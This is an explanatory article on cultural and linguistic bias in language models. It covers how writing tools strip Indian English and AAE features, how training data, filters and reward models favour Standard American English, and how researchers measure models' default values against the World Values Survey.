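# Cultural and linguistic bias in the outputs of generative language models

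## Language varieties, culture and how a language model produces text

Generative language models are the programs behind chat assistants and the "polish this" buttons in email software. Their cultural and linguistic bias is the tendency to favour some cultures and forms of language over others when they answer questions, judge people or rewrite text.

*When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (Navneet, Chandra and Zhang, 2026) shows a language model changing "Kindly do the needful & revert back at the earliest", an ordinary request in an Indian office, to "Please complete the task & respond promptly." The edit keeps the task and the urgency but drops "kindly", which in Indian English carries respect for someone higher up, along with "do the needful" and "revert back", meaning reply. These are cultural markers, which are words, politeness formulas or constructions typical of one form of a language.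 People typically ask a writing tool to make text clearer or more professional, not less Indian, yet all five models tested in the paper removed some markers.

Whether the edit repairs or damages the sentence depends on the status of "do the needful". The phrase is still ordinary business English in India, though several British readers who commented on Language Hat's blog post *Do the Needful* hear it as a joke or a euphemism. It is not a learner's mistake, as the post points to citations in the *Oxford English Dictionary* from 1681 to 1992, the earliest from an English letter writer.

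### Varieties and their standards

A language variety is any form of a language with its own regular grammar and vocabulary. The term covers both dialects and standard forms, so linguists can use it without having to decide which varieties count as separate languages, a distinction based on politics and social history rather than grammar. The Linguistic Society of America (1997) observed in its *Resolution on the Oakland "Ebonics" Issue* that people speak of Chinese "dialects" whose speakers cannot understand one another, and of Swedish and Norwegian as separate "languages" although their speakers mostly can.

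World Englishes are the established national varieties of English, such as Indian, Nigerian and Singaporean English. Each has conventions that its speakers share and outsiders have to learn. The Singaporean particle "lah" adjusts how forceful a remark sounds, and "my dear" in Nigerian English signals solidarity. Dictionaries record some of this vocabulary. Lim reports in *Indian words, from yoga poses to menu items, enter Oxford English Dictionary* that the *Oxford English Dictionary* added 70 Indian English words to the about 900 it already had.

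African American English (AAE), which many Black Americans speak and which some studies call AAVE, is a clear example of what linguists mean by "rule-governed". APiCS Online's survey chapter *African American English* glosses "Sue be singing" as "Sue usually sings". The uninflected "be", which linguists call habitual "be", marks an action or state that recurs. To someone who knows only Standard American English (SAE), the variety that US schools, offices and publishers expect, the sentence looks like a failed attempt at "Sue is singing". AAE speakers accept "Baptismal pools be behind the choir stands" as a remark about churches in general, but they reject the same sentence about one particular pool, because a pool's location is permanent rather than recurring. People who were getting SAE wrong would have no reason to make this distinction.

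Children learn the distinction early. In an experiment described in a UMass Amherst article, Janice Jackson, then a doctoral student, showed children a picture of Cookie Monster ill in bed without cookies while Elmo stood nearby eating some. When asked "Who be eating cookies?", Black children aged five or six chose Cookie Monster, who habitually eats them, while white children tended to point to Elmo. When asked "Who is eating cookies?", the Black children chose Elmo, who was eating them in the picture.

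Negative concord, the use of several negative words to express a single negation, is another regular feature of AAE. "I don't never have no problems" means "I don't ever have any problems". Standard Polish and Russian also have negative concord, so the school rule that two negatives make a positive does not hold for all languages. A third feature is the stressed word "BIN". "Sue BIN singing" means that Sue started singing long ago and is still singing.

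The Linguistic Society of America relied on evidence of this kind in 1997 when it resolved that AAE is systematic, like all natural varieties, and that labels such as "lazy" or "broken English" are incorrect and demeaning. The society was responding to a dispute over a school board in Oakland, California, which wanted teachers to take their pupils' variety into account when teaching Standard English. In the same resolution, the society affirmed that Americans benefit from learning Standard English.

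A standard variety gets its authority from the social standing of its speakers, not from better grammar. In *The Ideology of the Standard Language*, Milroy (2007) distinguishes standardisation from prestige, although the two usually occur together. Standardisation requires only that a community settle on one variant out of several, and any variant will do. If earlier generations had settled on "I seen it", then "I saw it" would now be the mistake. Samuel Johnson's eighteenth-century dictionary still accepted both "soap" and "sope". The choice between variants depends on the standing of the people who use them. On Milroy's account, prestige belongs first to speakers, and listeners then extend it to the speakers' language. For example, according to eCampusOntario's textbook *Human Language and Language Science*, an accent that is stigmatised in Britain can be considered refined in Canada. *Standard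 Language Myth* (2019) points out that dictionaries define standard English by reference to its "educated" speakers, and that one dictionary adds that most BBC announcers speak it.

Milroy points out that employers who are not allowed to openly reject an applicant for ethnicity or class can still reject one for "bad English". Because non-standard forms are more common among minorities and lower social classes, this excludes the same people. He also acknowledges that standard English is useful because more people understand it than understand any local dialect. A writer may therefore have good reasons to ask a tool for standard English. It becomes a problem when the tool supplies it unasked, or treats a non-standard variety as evidence about the person using it.

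### From a prompt to a sentence

A language model computes probabilities for the next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a standard textbook, illustrates this with the string "so long and thanks for". The model assigns a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and smaller values to other words. The program picks a word, say "all", adds it to the string and computes new probabilities, in which "the" has 0.77. It repeats this cycle until the model produces a signal to stop. A prompt, the text that the user types, is the beginning of the string. An answer to a question is a continuation that the model rates as probable after that question.

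The picking step can turn a mild tendency into a fixed pattern. Suppose a model asked to make an email more professional gives "Please" a probability of 0.6 as the opening word and "Kindly" 0.4. A program that draws words at random in proportion to their probabilities would open about four emails in ten with "Kindly", while a program that always takes the most likely word would open every email with "Please".

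The probabilities come from training, which adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model, called weights. In pre-training, developers give the model enormous quantities of text, largely from the web, and have it predict each word from the words before it. After each wrong guess, the training program adjusts the weights to make the correct word more likely next time. In learning to predict words, the model also learns grammar, facts and associations, as well as the habits of the people who wrote the text.

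A model that has only been pre-trained continues text, which is different from helping the user. Jurafsky and Martin give the example of an early GPT model that was asked to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old and produced another request, about the theory of gravity. Later training, called post-training, changes this behaviour. In one part of it, instruction tuning, developers train the model to predict suitable responses to many thousands of instructions. In another part, preference alignment, people or other language models mark the better of two answers to the same prompt, and an algorithm makes the model more likely to produce the chosen kind of answer and less likely to produce the rejected kind. Developers now often add training on problems with checkable solutions, such as mathematics.

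Preference alignment uses a few thousand or million judgements to guide a model on answers that no rater saw. Many developers do this with a reward model, a second model trained on the ratings to give the preferred answer in each pair the higher score. They then have the main model generate new answers and adjust it towards those that score well. (Some algorithms skip the reward model and learn from the pairs directly.) The reward model can learn to give high scores to whatever regularly pleased the raters, including a tone or a variety of English.

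### Cultural bias and linguistic bias

Researchers use "cultural bias" for at least three different properties of a model, and a result about one does not carry over to the others. *DiSCo* (Arora, Saraogi and colleagues, 2026), a test of everyday choices, explicitly distinguishes them.

Value bias concerns opinions. A model's answer to whether children should learn obedience or independence will be closer to what people say in some countries than in others. Knowledge bias concerns facts. A model may correctly describe the usual school lunch in Spain but get the one in Ethiopia wrong. Preference bias concerns questions with several good answers. When a user asks for a family game or a festive dish without mentioning a place, the model could draw on several cultures, but its suggestions keep coming from the same few.

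A model's suggestions can fail to reflect its cultural knowledge. For example, a model may describe an Ethiopian holiday meal well on request but never suggest one unprompted. Arora and colleagues tested something close to this by adding a cultural fact about every option to the prompt, and the models' choices hardly changed. The test is weaker than it looks because the added facts didn't name a target culture, so nothing in the prompt gave a model a reason to choose differently.

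Linguistic bias, by contrast, concerns the form of the language, whatever the subject. If a student asks in AAE for help with fractions and gets a worse answer than an SAE speaker would, that is linguistic bias, even though the question has no cultural content. A model can also show cultural bias without linguistic bias, for example by describing Lagos inaccurately in flawless SAE. The phrase "Kindly do the needful" involves both language and culture, because its wording follows a convention about how to address a superior.

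### Harms, and what researchers measure bias against

Work on fairness in machine learning commonly divides the resulting harm into representational, allocational and quality-of-service harm. A system does representational harm when it demeans, stereotypes or leaves out a group, for example by flagging an ordinary Indian English phrase as an error in a writing tool. It does allocational harm when it causes people to lose an opportunity or resource, for example when a company screens job applications with a model that scores AAE writers lower and they miss the interview as a result. It does quality-of-service harm when it works less well for some users.

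*Does Generative AI speak Nigerian-Pidgin?* (Adelani, Doğruöz and colleagues, 2024) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o translates English less well into Naija, a pidgin with about 120 million speakers in Nigeria, than into West African Pidgin English, the form in which the BBC publishes news. The two differ in vocabulary and word order. The test used the same 500 Wikipedia sentences in both forms. On BLEU, which scores overlap with a reference translation from 0 to 100, GPT-4o reached 53.8 for the BBC's form and 26.7 for Naija. Adding five sample translations to the prompt raised the score for the BBC's form to 64.9, but the score for Naija only to 30.0.

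Much of that gap comes from the varieties themselves. The BBC's form is so close to English that untranslated English sentences score about 47 against it on the same scale, compared with 23 against Naija. GPT-4o, given five examples, improved on those baselines by about 18 points for the BBC's form and 7 for Naija. The model still serves the two varieties unequally, but the difference is smaller than the raw scores suggest. Naija's lack of a fixed spelling may also lower the scores of correct translations.

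The example shows that judgments of bias depend heavily on the standard used, and each kind of bias has its own standard. For knowledge, the standard is the correct answer, which is fairly uncontroversial as long as one answer holds for a whole country.

To assess the values in a model's answers, researchers usually compare its survey responses with those of a population, and they call the closeness of the match cultural alignment. The result depends on which population they choose. When countries disagree on a question, a model with one fixed answer will be close to some and far from others, so it cannot be unbiased towards all of them. A close match is also not always desirable. In a country where most respondents say that men have more right to scarce jobs than women, a perfectly aligned model would repeat that view.

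Arora and colleagues measure preferences against an equal share for each culture. They count how often a model picks each culture's option, divide by how often that option was offered, and rescale the results to add up to one. With twelve cultures, an unbiased model would give each 1/12, or 0.083. Averaged over six models, the United Kingdom received 0.182 and China 0.098, so both count as favoured. If the expected shares were instead proportional to population, China, which has more than half of the twelve places' inhabitants, would be by far the most neglected, and the UK would look even more favoured. The results also depend on which cultures are listed, and this list includes both Indonesia and West Java, an Indonesian province.

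Linguistic bias is usually judged by whether a model treats equal content equally. Matched guise probing depends directly on this standard, since researchers give a model the same content in two varieties and compare what it says about the writer. Equal content is hard to arrange. A researcher who pairs "she be working" with "she is working" has changed the meaning along with the dialect, and a model that responds differently to the two may be reading them correctly. Equal treatment is also ambiguous. A tool that turns every email into SAE applies one rule to everybody, but it barely changes the email of a writer in Ohio and can change that of a writer in Mumbai so much that it no longer sounds like their own.

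## How training gives a model its cultural and linguistic defaults

A writing tool that changes "do the needful" to Standard American English learned to do so at some point between the collection of its training text and the last round of ratings. At each stage, developers make choices that could favour one language variety or culture, such as which web pages to keep and whom to pay to rate outputs. Researchers can inspect some of these choices directly, but they have to infer others from the finished models because companies seldom publish their training text or say who their raters are.

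### What developers collect and what they throw away

Just over half of all websites are in English, but the English share of a model's training text can be much higher. In its 2023 paper on Llama 2, Meta reported that about 90% of the pre-training text was in English and 0.17% was in German, the next most common language it could identify. A year later, Meta reported that languages other than English made up about 8% of Llama 3's training text. OpenAI has not released GPT-4o's training text, so outsiders cannot measure its language shares.

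The amount of text in a language variety also depends less on how many people speak it than on who publishes in it. Adelani and colleagues cite a count of about 160,000 sentences online in the BBC's West African pidgin and only about 25,000 in Naija, despite its many speakers. The BBC opened its pidgin news site in 2017, while Wikipedia accepted Naija as one of its languages only in 2022. GPT-4o's weaker translations into Naija are consistent with this imbalance, although nobody has varied the amount of Naija in training to see whether the translations improve.

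AAE is scarce even in collections that are almost entirely English. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) searched twelve open collections with a classifier that estimates from a text's wording how likely it is to be AAE. The classifier labeled 0.007% of documents as AAE in RedPajama, which was built to reproduce the training data of an earlier Llama model. The highest share was 0.18%, in a lightly filtered successor to RedPajama.

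The classifier makes many mistakes. Three native speakers of AAE with a background in linguistics checked 1,054 texts that it had picked out of C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Even where the classifier put the probability of AAE above 90%, they found features of AAE in only 23% of the texts. Many of the others were lists of search terms and names of artists such as Lil Wayne. The classifier's makers fitted it to tweets, so it may also miss some AAE, and the exact share is unknown.

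Much of the AAE that gets into the training data poorly reflects how people talk. The three speakers judged 51% of the C4 texts with AAE features unlikely to come from a native speaker. Some came from companies' social media accounts ("Ball out by clicking the link below"). About 12% of the documents that the classifier labelled AAE shared eight-token sequences with hip hop lyrics.

Filtering removes some of the little AAE text in the training data. Raw web text is full of spam and pornography, so developers use programs to filter it. The simplest method is to delete every page containing a word on a block list. C4 exists with and without this filtering, so the effect can be calculated from the document counts that Deas and colleagues give. The block list reduced the whole collection from 395 million documents to 365 million, a loss of about 8%, but reduced the documents labelled AAE from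 447,032 to 280,604, a loss of 37%. It also partly served its purpose, since the speakers found fewer offensive and stereotyping texts in the filtered version.

Newer filters score each text on how English, how harmless or how well written it appears, and developers keep the texts that score high. Developers may train a quality filter with Wikipedia as the example of good text. Deas and colleagues ran 16 such filters on web texts, half of which the classifier had labelled as AAE and half as the English of white Americans. Thirteen filters gave the AAE texts lower scores on average.

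The classifier's mistakes weaken both results. The filter test used texts that the classifier had rated at least 80% likely to be AAE, but in C4 fewer than a third of texts with such ratings contained any AAE. When the filter gave these texts low scores, it may often have been correctly marking down lists of search terms. The block-list result has better support, because a second program, which looks for grammatical constructions such as "he running", found fewer of every construction it checked after filtering.

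### English inside multilingual models

A model trained on so much English may rely on it even when neither the question nor the answer is in English. Wendler and colleagues tested this on Llama 2 in *Do Llamas Work in English?* (2024). A language model passes text through a stack of layers and normally converts only the last layer's output into word probabilities. The researchers applied the same conversion to the earlier layers, which gives a rough estimate of the words the model would predict if it stopped there.

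Researchers tested one family of language models, trained mostly on English text, using prompts with one correct next word, such as a request to translate a French word into Chinese. In the middle layers, the English equivalent typically had a higher probability than the Chinese word, which overtook it only towards the end. The researchers interpret this as a sign that the middle layers represent concepts in a form closer to English words than to Chinese ones. It doesn't have to mean that the model translates everything into English first. They tested only single words and did not examine whether American or British customs come along with the English, which is plausible but still a guess.

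### How reward models score AAE

In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 post-training reward models in isolation. They took RewardBench, a standard set of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer, and removed the programming questions, leaving 1,843 items. They then converted every prompt and answer into African American English with two sets of rules, one for grammar and one for spellings that reflect pronunciation. A reward model gets an item right if it scores the better answer higher, and the conversion should not change which answer is better.

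All 17 reward models got fewer items right in African American English (AAE) than in Standard American English (SAE). Accuracy fell by four percentage points on average and by seven at most, and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models. When a prompt asked in SAE for the PIN of a partner's iPhone, one reward model scored a refusal above the answer "1234". When the prompt became "What my partner iPhone PIN?", the same model scored "1234" higher.

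The researchers also compared how the models scored the same answer in SAE and in AAE. They measured the difference as an effect size, the average gap divided by how much the gaps vary, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.8 as large. All 17 models scored the SAE version higher on average, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. They did so even when the prompt was in AAE, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85. Training a chat model on such scores would push it to answer AAE speakers in SAE.

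These results depend on rule-generated AAE. AAE-speaking linguistics students rated posts converted with the spelling rules 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for sounding natural, so a reward model could be giving low scores to awkward writing rather than to AAE. The researchers therefore also tested 2,365 pairs of AAE that people had written or spoken, mostly tweets, and SAE versions by human translators. Six models scored SAE significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no significant difference. This test is also limited, because the tweets were not responses to prompts and the models had to score them without one.

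The drop in accuracy is the firmer finding, since both answers to an AAE prompt were altered by the same rules and were presumably about equally awkward. But awkward text may be harder to judge. Mire and colleagues suggest that the drop comes partly from a shortage of AAE in the data used to train reward models. They measured the shortage but did not train a reward model on more AAE to test whether the drop would shrink.

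### The raters and the word "delve"

Companies often hire raters in countries where wages are low and many people know English. In 2024 this practice became part of a public argument over the word "delve". The investor and essayist Paul Graham wrote on X that its use in an unsolicited email was a sign of ChatGPT. Such inferences can lead to false accusations of AI use. TheCable reported that Nigerians criticised the post. In a *Guardian* column, the journalist Alex Hern wrote that "delve" is much more common in Nigerian business English than in England or the US, and that African workers passed it on to ChatGPT through their ratings.

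There is fairly good evidence that models start to overuse words like "delve" during post-training. Juzek and Ward (2024), in *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, had ChatGPT-3.5 rewrite about 10,000 medical abstracts. It used "delves" 183 times per million words, compared with about 0.3 in human-written medical abstracts and below 4 in news text, Wikipedia and a large archive of preprints. ChatGPT is therefore unlikely to have copied the frequency from its pre-training text.

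The same researchers measured how predictable the human abstracts and ChatGPT's rewrites were to Llama 2 before and after post-training. Lower scores mean the text is more predictable. With the untuned model, the human abstracts scored 1.62 and ChatGPT's scored 1.63. With the chat version, the scores were 1.05 and 0.89. The ChatGPT style was therefore more predictable than the human style after post-training, although the measure reflects the whole style and not just a few words.

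In *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, Juzek and Ward (2025) had Llama 3.2 continue medical abstracts before and after post-training. Its use of "nuanced" rose from 0.6 to 51 per million words. The researchers then recruited 400 people, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to compare pairs of abstracts on the same topic and choose one from each pair. One abstract in each pair contained many of the words that had become more frequent, and the other contained few. Nearly half of the ratings failed the quality checks. In the remaining 4,039, people chose the abstract with more of these words 52.4% of the time.

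Juzek and Ward hypothesize that training on very large numbers of such judgements can turn this slight preference into a strong habit, but they did not test this by training a model on the ratings.

The claim that the words come from Nigerian or African English has much weaker support. In 2024 Juzek and Ward looked up 21 overused words in the International Corpus of English, which samples many national varieties, and found that they were not especially common in any variety. *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes* (2026) reports that in a large corpus of online news, "delve" is most frequent in several Asian varieties, including those of Malaysia, Hong Kong and India. Nigeria and Ghana are not near the top. Hern was writing about business correspondence rather than news, but gave no corpus evidence for the claim.

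The 2025 experiment cannot support the claim, because it had no raters from Britain or the US and so cannot show that Africans like these words more than other people do. Juzek and Ward also removed every abstract containing "delve" beforehand, because the word had become notorious. They suggest the preference may have other causes, since raters tend to be young and most of the words were already becoming more common before ChatGPT. Tired raters skimming an unfamiliar text may also treat a word like "intricate" as a sign of quality, wherever they come from.

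### Llama before and after a closure in Nigeria

A single word is a narrow test of whether raters' English influences a model's. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked at style more broadly, using an outside event as a natural experiment. In March 2024 the data company Scale AI cut off Nigerian workers from Remotasks, its platform for rating and labelling work. Meta released Llama 2 before the closure, in July 2023, and Llama 3.1 after it, in July 2024. If Nigerians helped to rate the earlier model but not the later one, post-training should have made only the earlier one's style more like Nigerian English. Chooi left out Llama 3, which came out six weeks after the closure, because Nigerians could still have worked on it.

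Chooi gave the same prompts from two standard test sets to the base (pre-trained only) and chat versions of both families. Each model's output contained between 220,000 and 260,000 word pairs (any two neighbouring words, such as "it is"). Chooi counted how often each pair occurred in the outputs, in about 400,000 words of written Nigerian English, and in a sample of several million words of US English.

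The Jensen-Shannon distance turns two such sets of counts into one number. For every word pair, let p be its share of all pairs in one text, q its share in the other, and m the average of p and q. The distance is then

√( ½ Σ p·log₂(p/m) + ½ Σ q·log₂(q/m) ),

where Σ means adding up over all word pairs. It is 0 if the two texts use every pair at the same rate and 1 if they have no pair in common. Suppose there were only two word pairs, and one text used them in the proportion 80 to 20 and the other 20 to 80. Every m would be 0.5, and the distance would come to about 0.53.

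| Model | Distance to Nigerian English | Distance to US English | US distance minus Nigerian distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2, chat | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
| Llama 3.1, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1, chat | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

The last column shows how much closer a model is to Nigerian than to US English. The two base models have the same value, which suggests that pre-training did not make the families differ on this measure. Post-training raised the value by 0.0033 in Llama 2 and lowered it by 0.0016 in Llama 3.1. The gap between these changes, 0.0049, is a difference-in-differences, which cancels out any effect post-training had on both families alike.

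Both chat models ended up further from Nigerian English than their base versions, as the second column shows. Chooi describes Llama 2 as having moved toward Nigerian English, but this is true only relative to US English, because Llama 2 moved away from US English more than it did from Nigerian English. The shifts are also small, and Chooi gives no margins of error for them.

The word pairs behind the shift offer some support for Chooi's reading. Pairs such as "it is" and "is not" were more common in the Nigerian texts and in Llama 2's chat output, while "it's a" and "it's not" were more common in the US texts and Llama 3.1's output. Chooi links this to studies describing a preference for formal English in Nigeria, where most people learn the language at school. Post-training does not always make models more formal, since Llama 3.1 did not drop its contractions as Llama 2 did.

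However, the two collections of human text also differ in genre, as Chooi acknowledges. The US list includes "I was", "and then" and "do you", which sound like stories and conversation, while the Nigerian list includes "such as" and "should be", which sound like essays and reports. Llama 2 may just have learned to write more like a report.

Other things also changed between the two models. Chooi compared a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, although Meta also offers a Llama 2 closer in size to that Llama 3.1. Meta may have used different example answers for instruction tuning, and a decision to make the later model chattier would produce the same pattern even if the raters stayed the same. Meta also changed the post-training algorithm, from using reward models to steer the chat model in Llama 2 to learning directly from pairs of answers in Llama 3. No outsider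 has confirmed that Nigerians rated Llama 2. Chooi infers it from Scale AI's wide use in the industry and from Meta's later purchase of 49% of the company.

Chooi's counts for "delve" do not settle the older dispute. The word was about four times as frequent in the Nigerian texts as in the US ones, but the Nigerian figure is based on five word pairs containing "delve". Since a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to two pairs, those five may come from as few as three uses. The chat version of Llama 3.1, which came after the closure, produced 12 such pairs, compared with seven for Llama 2. If Nigerian raters were the source of "delve", one would expect fewer from Llama 3.1, though with so few cases either number could be due to chance.

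### A model built for Arabic

If training text sets a model's cultural defaults, then training on another culture's text should change them. AceGPT-7B, a Saudi-Chinese model whose developers trained it further on Arabic text, seems well suited to testing this. In *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, Nguyen and Ahmad (2026) asked it and eleven other models ten survey questions to place them on a map that arranges countries by their people's values.

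AceGPT could not be placed on the map because it refused to answer the question about national pride under all 30 wordings of the prompt. For illustration only, the researchers replaced the missing answer with the midpoint of the scale. This put AceGPT closest to countries in East Asia and Eastern Europe, with no country from the Middle East or North Africa nearby. Nguyen and Ahmad take this as evidence against the view that training text explains the defaults, but warn that the position is not a valid measurement.

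AceGPT is only weak evidence against the view that training text explains a model's defaults. All the questions were in English, and an Arabic prompt might have brought out other answers. The test also did not include Llama 2, the model AceGPT is based on, so it cannot show whether the Arabic training changed the answers. And because about 90% of Llama 2's pre-training text was English, AceGPT could keep largely Western defaults even if training text were the entire explanation. The Chinese Qwen2.5 models are a somewhat better counterexample. They learned from a great deal of Chinese text, yet all three that the researchers tested landed in the same half of the map as the American models. But they also learned from English text and answered in English.

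### Which causes researchers have tested

Each of the best-tested links in this chain covers only a small part of it. When Mire and colleagues changed only the language variety of a text, reward models' scores changed, at least for AAE generated by rules. When Juzek and Ward changed how many of the suspect words an abstract contained, raters' choices shifted slightly. Comparisons of Llama before and after post-training show that post-training changes the model's vocabulary, but they can't separate the effect of instruction tuning from that of preference ratings, because post-training includes both.

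The claims that dialect filtering and raters' own English affect what a finished chat model writes are inferences. Testing them would require training the same model twice with one thing changed. Chooi suggests using identical base models and instruction tuning, but raters from different English-speaking countries. Existing models allow a check without new training. The closure of Remotasks also shut out Kenyan workers but not Filipino workers, so if raters pass on their English, the gap between the two Llama families should appear again for Kenyan English and not for Philippine English.

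## Measuring the values a model expresses by default

Researchers who measure cultural alignment often use human answers from the World Values Survey, which has run since 1981 and covers 120 countries. King's College London's *Trust in trouble?* (2023) describes it as the largest social survey in the world. According to the survey's notes on its seventh wave, which began in 2017, interviewers mostly questioned people face to face, and each national team translated the questionnaire into every language spoken by at least 15% of the population. Respondents say, for example, how important God is in their lives, whether most people can be trusted, and whether greater respect for authority would be a good thing.

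### Ten questions and a map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel used ten of the survey's questions to draw a map on which countries with similar values lie close together. The vertical axis runs from traditional to secular-rational values. *Inglehart's values* lists five items for this axis: the importance of God, whether abortion can be justified, national pride, respect for authority, and an index of whether people want children to learn obedience and religious faith or independence and determination. The horizontal axis runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values, which stress well-being and tolerance. It depends mainly on the other five questions, which cover happiness, trust, signing petitions, homosexuality and national priorities.

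A statistical method called principal component analysis produces the axes. It finds the weighted sum of the ten answers that varies most across respondents, then a second sum that is uncorrelated with the first. Each respondent gets a score on both sums, and a country's coordinates are its respondents' average scores after rescaling. The two sums account for 39% of the variation in people's answers, so a country and a model can have the same position on the map even if their answers to several questions differ.

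*Cultural Bias and Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (Tao, Viberg and colleagues, 2023), published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2024, placed five OpenAI models on this map, from GPT-3 to GPT-4o. Much of the later work followed its approach. Each prompt told the model that it was "an average human being" answering a survey, asked one of the ten questions, and requested only a number or option. No prompt named a country. The researchers repeated the questions with ten different openings, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen", for every model except GPT-3, which OpenAI withdrew too early. They converted the answers into map coordinates using the weights derived from the human data and averaged the results.

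GPT-4o was closest to Finland (0.20 map units away), Andorra (0.21) and the Netherlands (0.45), and furthest from Jordan (4.10), Libya (4.00) and Ghana (3.95). All five models fell on the self-expression side of the map, nearest to English-speaking and Protestant European countries. They agreed much less on the vertical axis, where GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o gave fairly secular answers and GPT-3 and GPT-4 were close to the world average. The researchers saw no trend from older to newer models.

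The prompt asked the model to answer as an average human being, so correct answers would have placed it near the middle of the map, not next to Finland. Tao and colleagues suggest that the cause could be the English prompts, the mix of training text or the values of a US-based development team, but their test can't separate these causes. They also warn that a model's survey answers may not predict what it writes when asked for help with an email.

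### Comparing the spread of answers

A country's position on the map is an average, so it doesn't show how much its people disagree. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues at Anthropic (2023) instead compared the full distribution of answers. They collected 2,556 multiple-choice questions, 353 from the World Values Survey and the rest from the Pew Research Center's international polls. For each question, they compared the probability that one of Anthropic's models assigned to each option with the share of a country's respondents who chose it.

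They scored the match with the Jensen-Shannon distance, the measure that Chooi applied to word pairs, with answer options in place of the word pairs. Subtracting the distance from 1 turns it into a similarity, and the score for a country is the average over all n questions:

similarity = (1/n) Σ [1 − distance(model's probabilities, country's shares)].

In one question, people had to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. If everyone else chose democracy, the similarity between the model's answers and people's answers is about 0.55 for the United States and 0.22 for Russia.

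The American score is low even though the model's most probable answer was also the majority's, because the measure penalises a model for being nearly certain where people are split. A model that gave each option 50% would score about 0.92 for the United States and 0.70 for Russia, higher than the real model in both countries. Durmus and colleagues note that preference training tends to make models overconfident in this way. A low similarity score can therefore mean that a model gives a different answer from a population, or that it gives the population's most common answer too consistently.

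Comparing scores across countries is more informative than looking at a single country's score, because the model's overconfidence affects all the scores, though not equally. *CultureBank* (2024) measures imbalance by the spread of similarity scores across countries. For the human survey data, Durmus and colleagues counted every respondent once, whereas *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of Asian public opinion, weights respondents so that the sample better matches the population.

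By default, the Anthropic model's answers were most similar to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. The model was trained mostly on English text, and its raters were mainly North Americans. The amount of preference training had no strong effect on whose opinions its answers resembled, which is some evidence that the raters were not the main cause.

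### Advice on ten family and work dilemmas

Few people ask a chatbot to rate the importance of God, and a model may answer more carefully when a question looks like a test. The April 2026 audit *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) therefore asked Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash for advice on ten personal dilemmas. In one, a newly married woman's husband wants her to give up her career. In another, the eldest child of ageing parents has a job offer abroad. Each prompt ended with "What should I do?"

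The prompts presented the dilemmas as coming from users in ten countries. For the United States, the prompt was in English and named no country. Each of the other nine countries had three versions: one in the local language, one in the local language with a sentence such as "I am from India", and one in English with that sentence. This produced 840 answers. The paper's abstract gives the number of languages as seven, but its list of countries includes nine.

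Two other language models, Llama 3.3 70B and DeepSeek-V3, rated every answer from 1 for strongly collectivist to 5 for strongly individualist, with 3 as balanced. Their ratings agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.575. Jeripity Venkata averaged the two ratings and subtracted a value for the user's country, which was meant to put its people's answers to a related World Values Survey question on the same scale. If the advice scored 3.9 and the country 2.1, the gap would be +1.8, meaning the advice was more individualist than local opinion.

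The gap averaged +0.76 overall, with +0.92 for GPT-5.4, +0.89 for Claude and +0.46 for Gemini. Nigeria had the largest gap of any country, at +1.85, and India's was +0.82. Japan was the only country where the advice was more collectivist than the survey value, at −0.43. Jeripity Venkata concludes that the models have absorbed an outdated stereotype of group-minded Japan.

However, the models gave Nigerian and Japanese users much more similar advice than the gaps of +1.85 and −0.43 suggest. The advice averaged about 3.9 for Nigerian users and 3.7 for Japanese users, while the survey values were about 2.1 and 4.1. The difference between the survey values accounts for nine-tenths of the difference between the gaps. The country results are therefore only as reliable as the survey values, which have two serious problems.

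First, four of the five survey items have numbers that do not match their labels. The audit lists Q45 as attitudes to divorce, but in the World Values Survey's questionnaire for the same wave, Q45 asks about greater respect for authority. Q71, listed as deference to authority, asks about confidence in the government. Q75, listed as gender roles, asks about confidence in universities, and Q31, listed as obedience, asks whether men make better business executives. Only Q6, on religion, matches. If the numbers are right and the labels wrong, the audit compared advice about a working wife with people's trust in universities.

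The second problem is the conversion to the 1–5 scale. The paper states that 1 and 5 are the ends of each question's answer scale, but several countries have values of exactly 1.00 or 5.00, which would require every respondent to have given the same extreme answer. For the United States on Q71, the stated formula also gives about 3.56 with the raw answer counts in the World Values Survey (2024) catalogue entry, while the audit has 4.10. The values look as if they were rescaled so that the lowest and highest countries in some group got 1 and 5. If so, they show which countries are more individualist than others, but subtracting them from the ratings of the advice does not measure how far the advice is from local opinion.

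The ratings do not depend on the survey. For nine of the ten countries, the advice averaged between about 3.6 and 4.2, which is on the individualist side of balanced, and for India it averaged 3.0. This is modest evidence of an individualist default. The two rating models may share that default, which would skew what they rate as balanced. Many of the dilemmas also include a clear personal wish, such as not wanting to give up a career, and advice that respects the wish will count as individualist.

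The audit's comparison of prompts is more useful. Nigeria gives a clean test of the effect of naming a country, because its local-language prompt was also in English. The advice averaged 4.17 without the country and 3.77 and 3.78 in two identical runs with "I am from Nigeria". The rating models were told the user's country, but this probably had very little influence on the scores. The prompt without a country was the same as the American prompt, and answers to it scored 4.23 when the rating models were told the user was American, compared with 4.17 when they were told the user was Nigerian. Across the nine countries, adding the country to a local-language prompt lowered the average from 3.94 to 3.74, although it raised the scores for Brazil and Germany.

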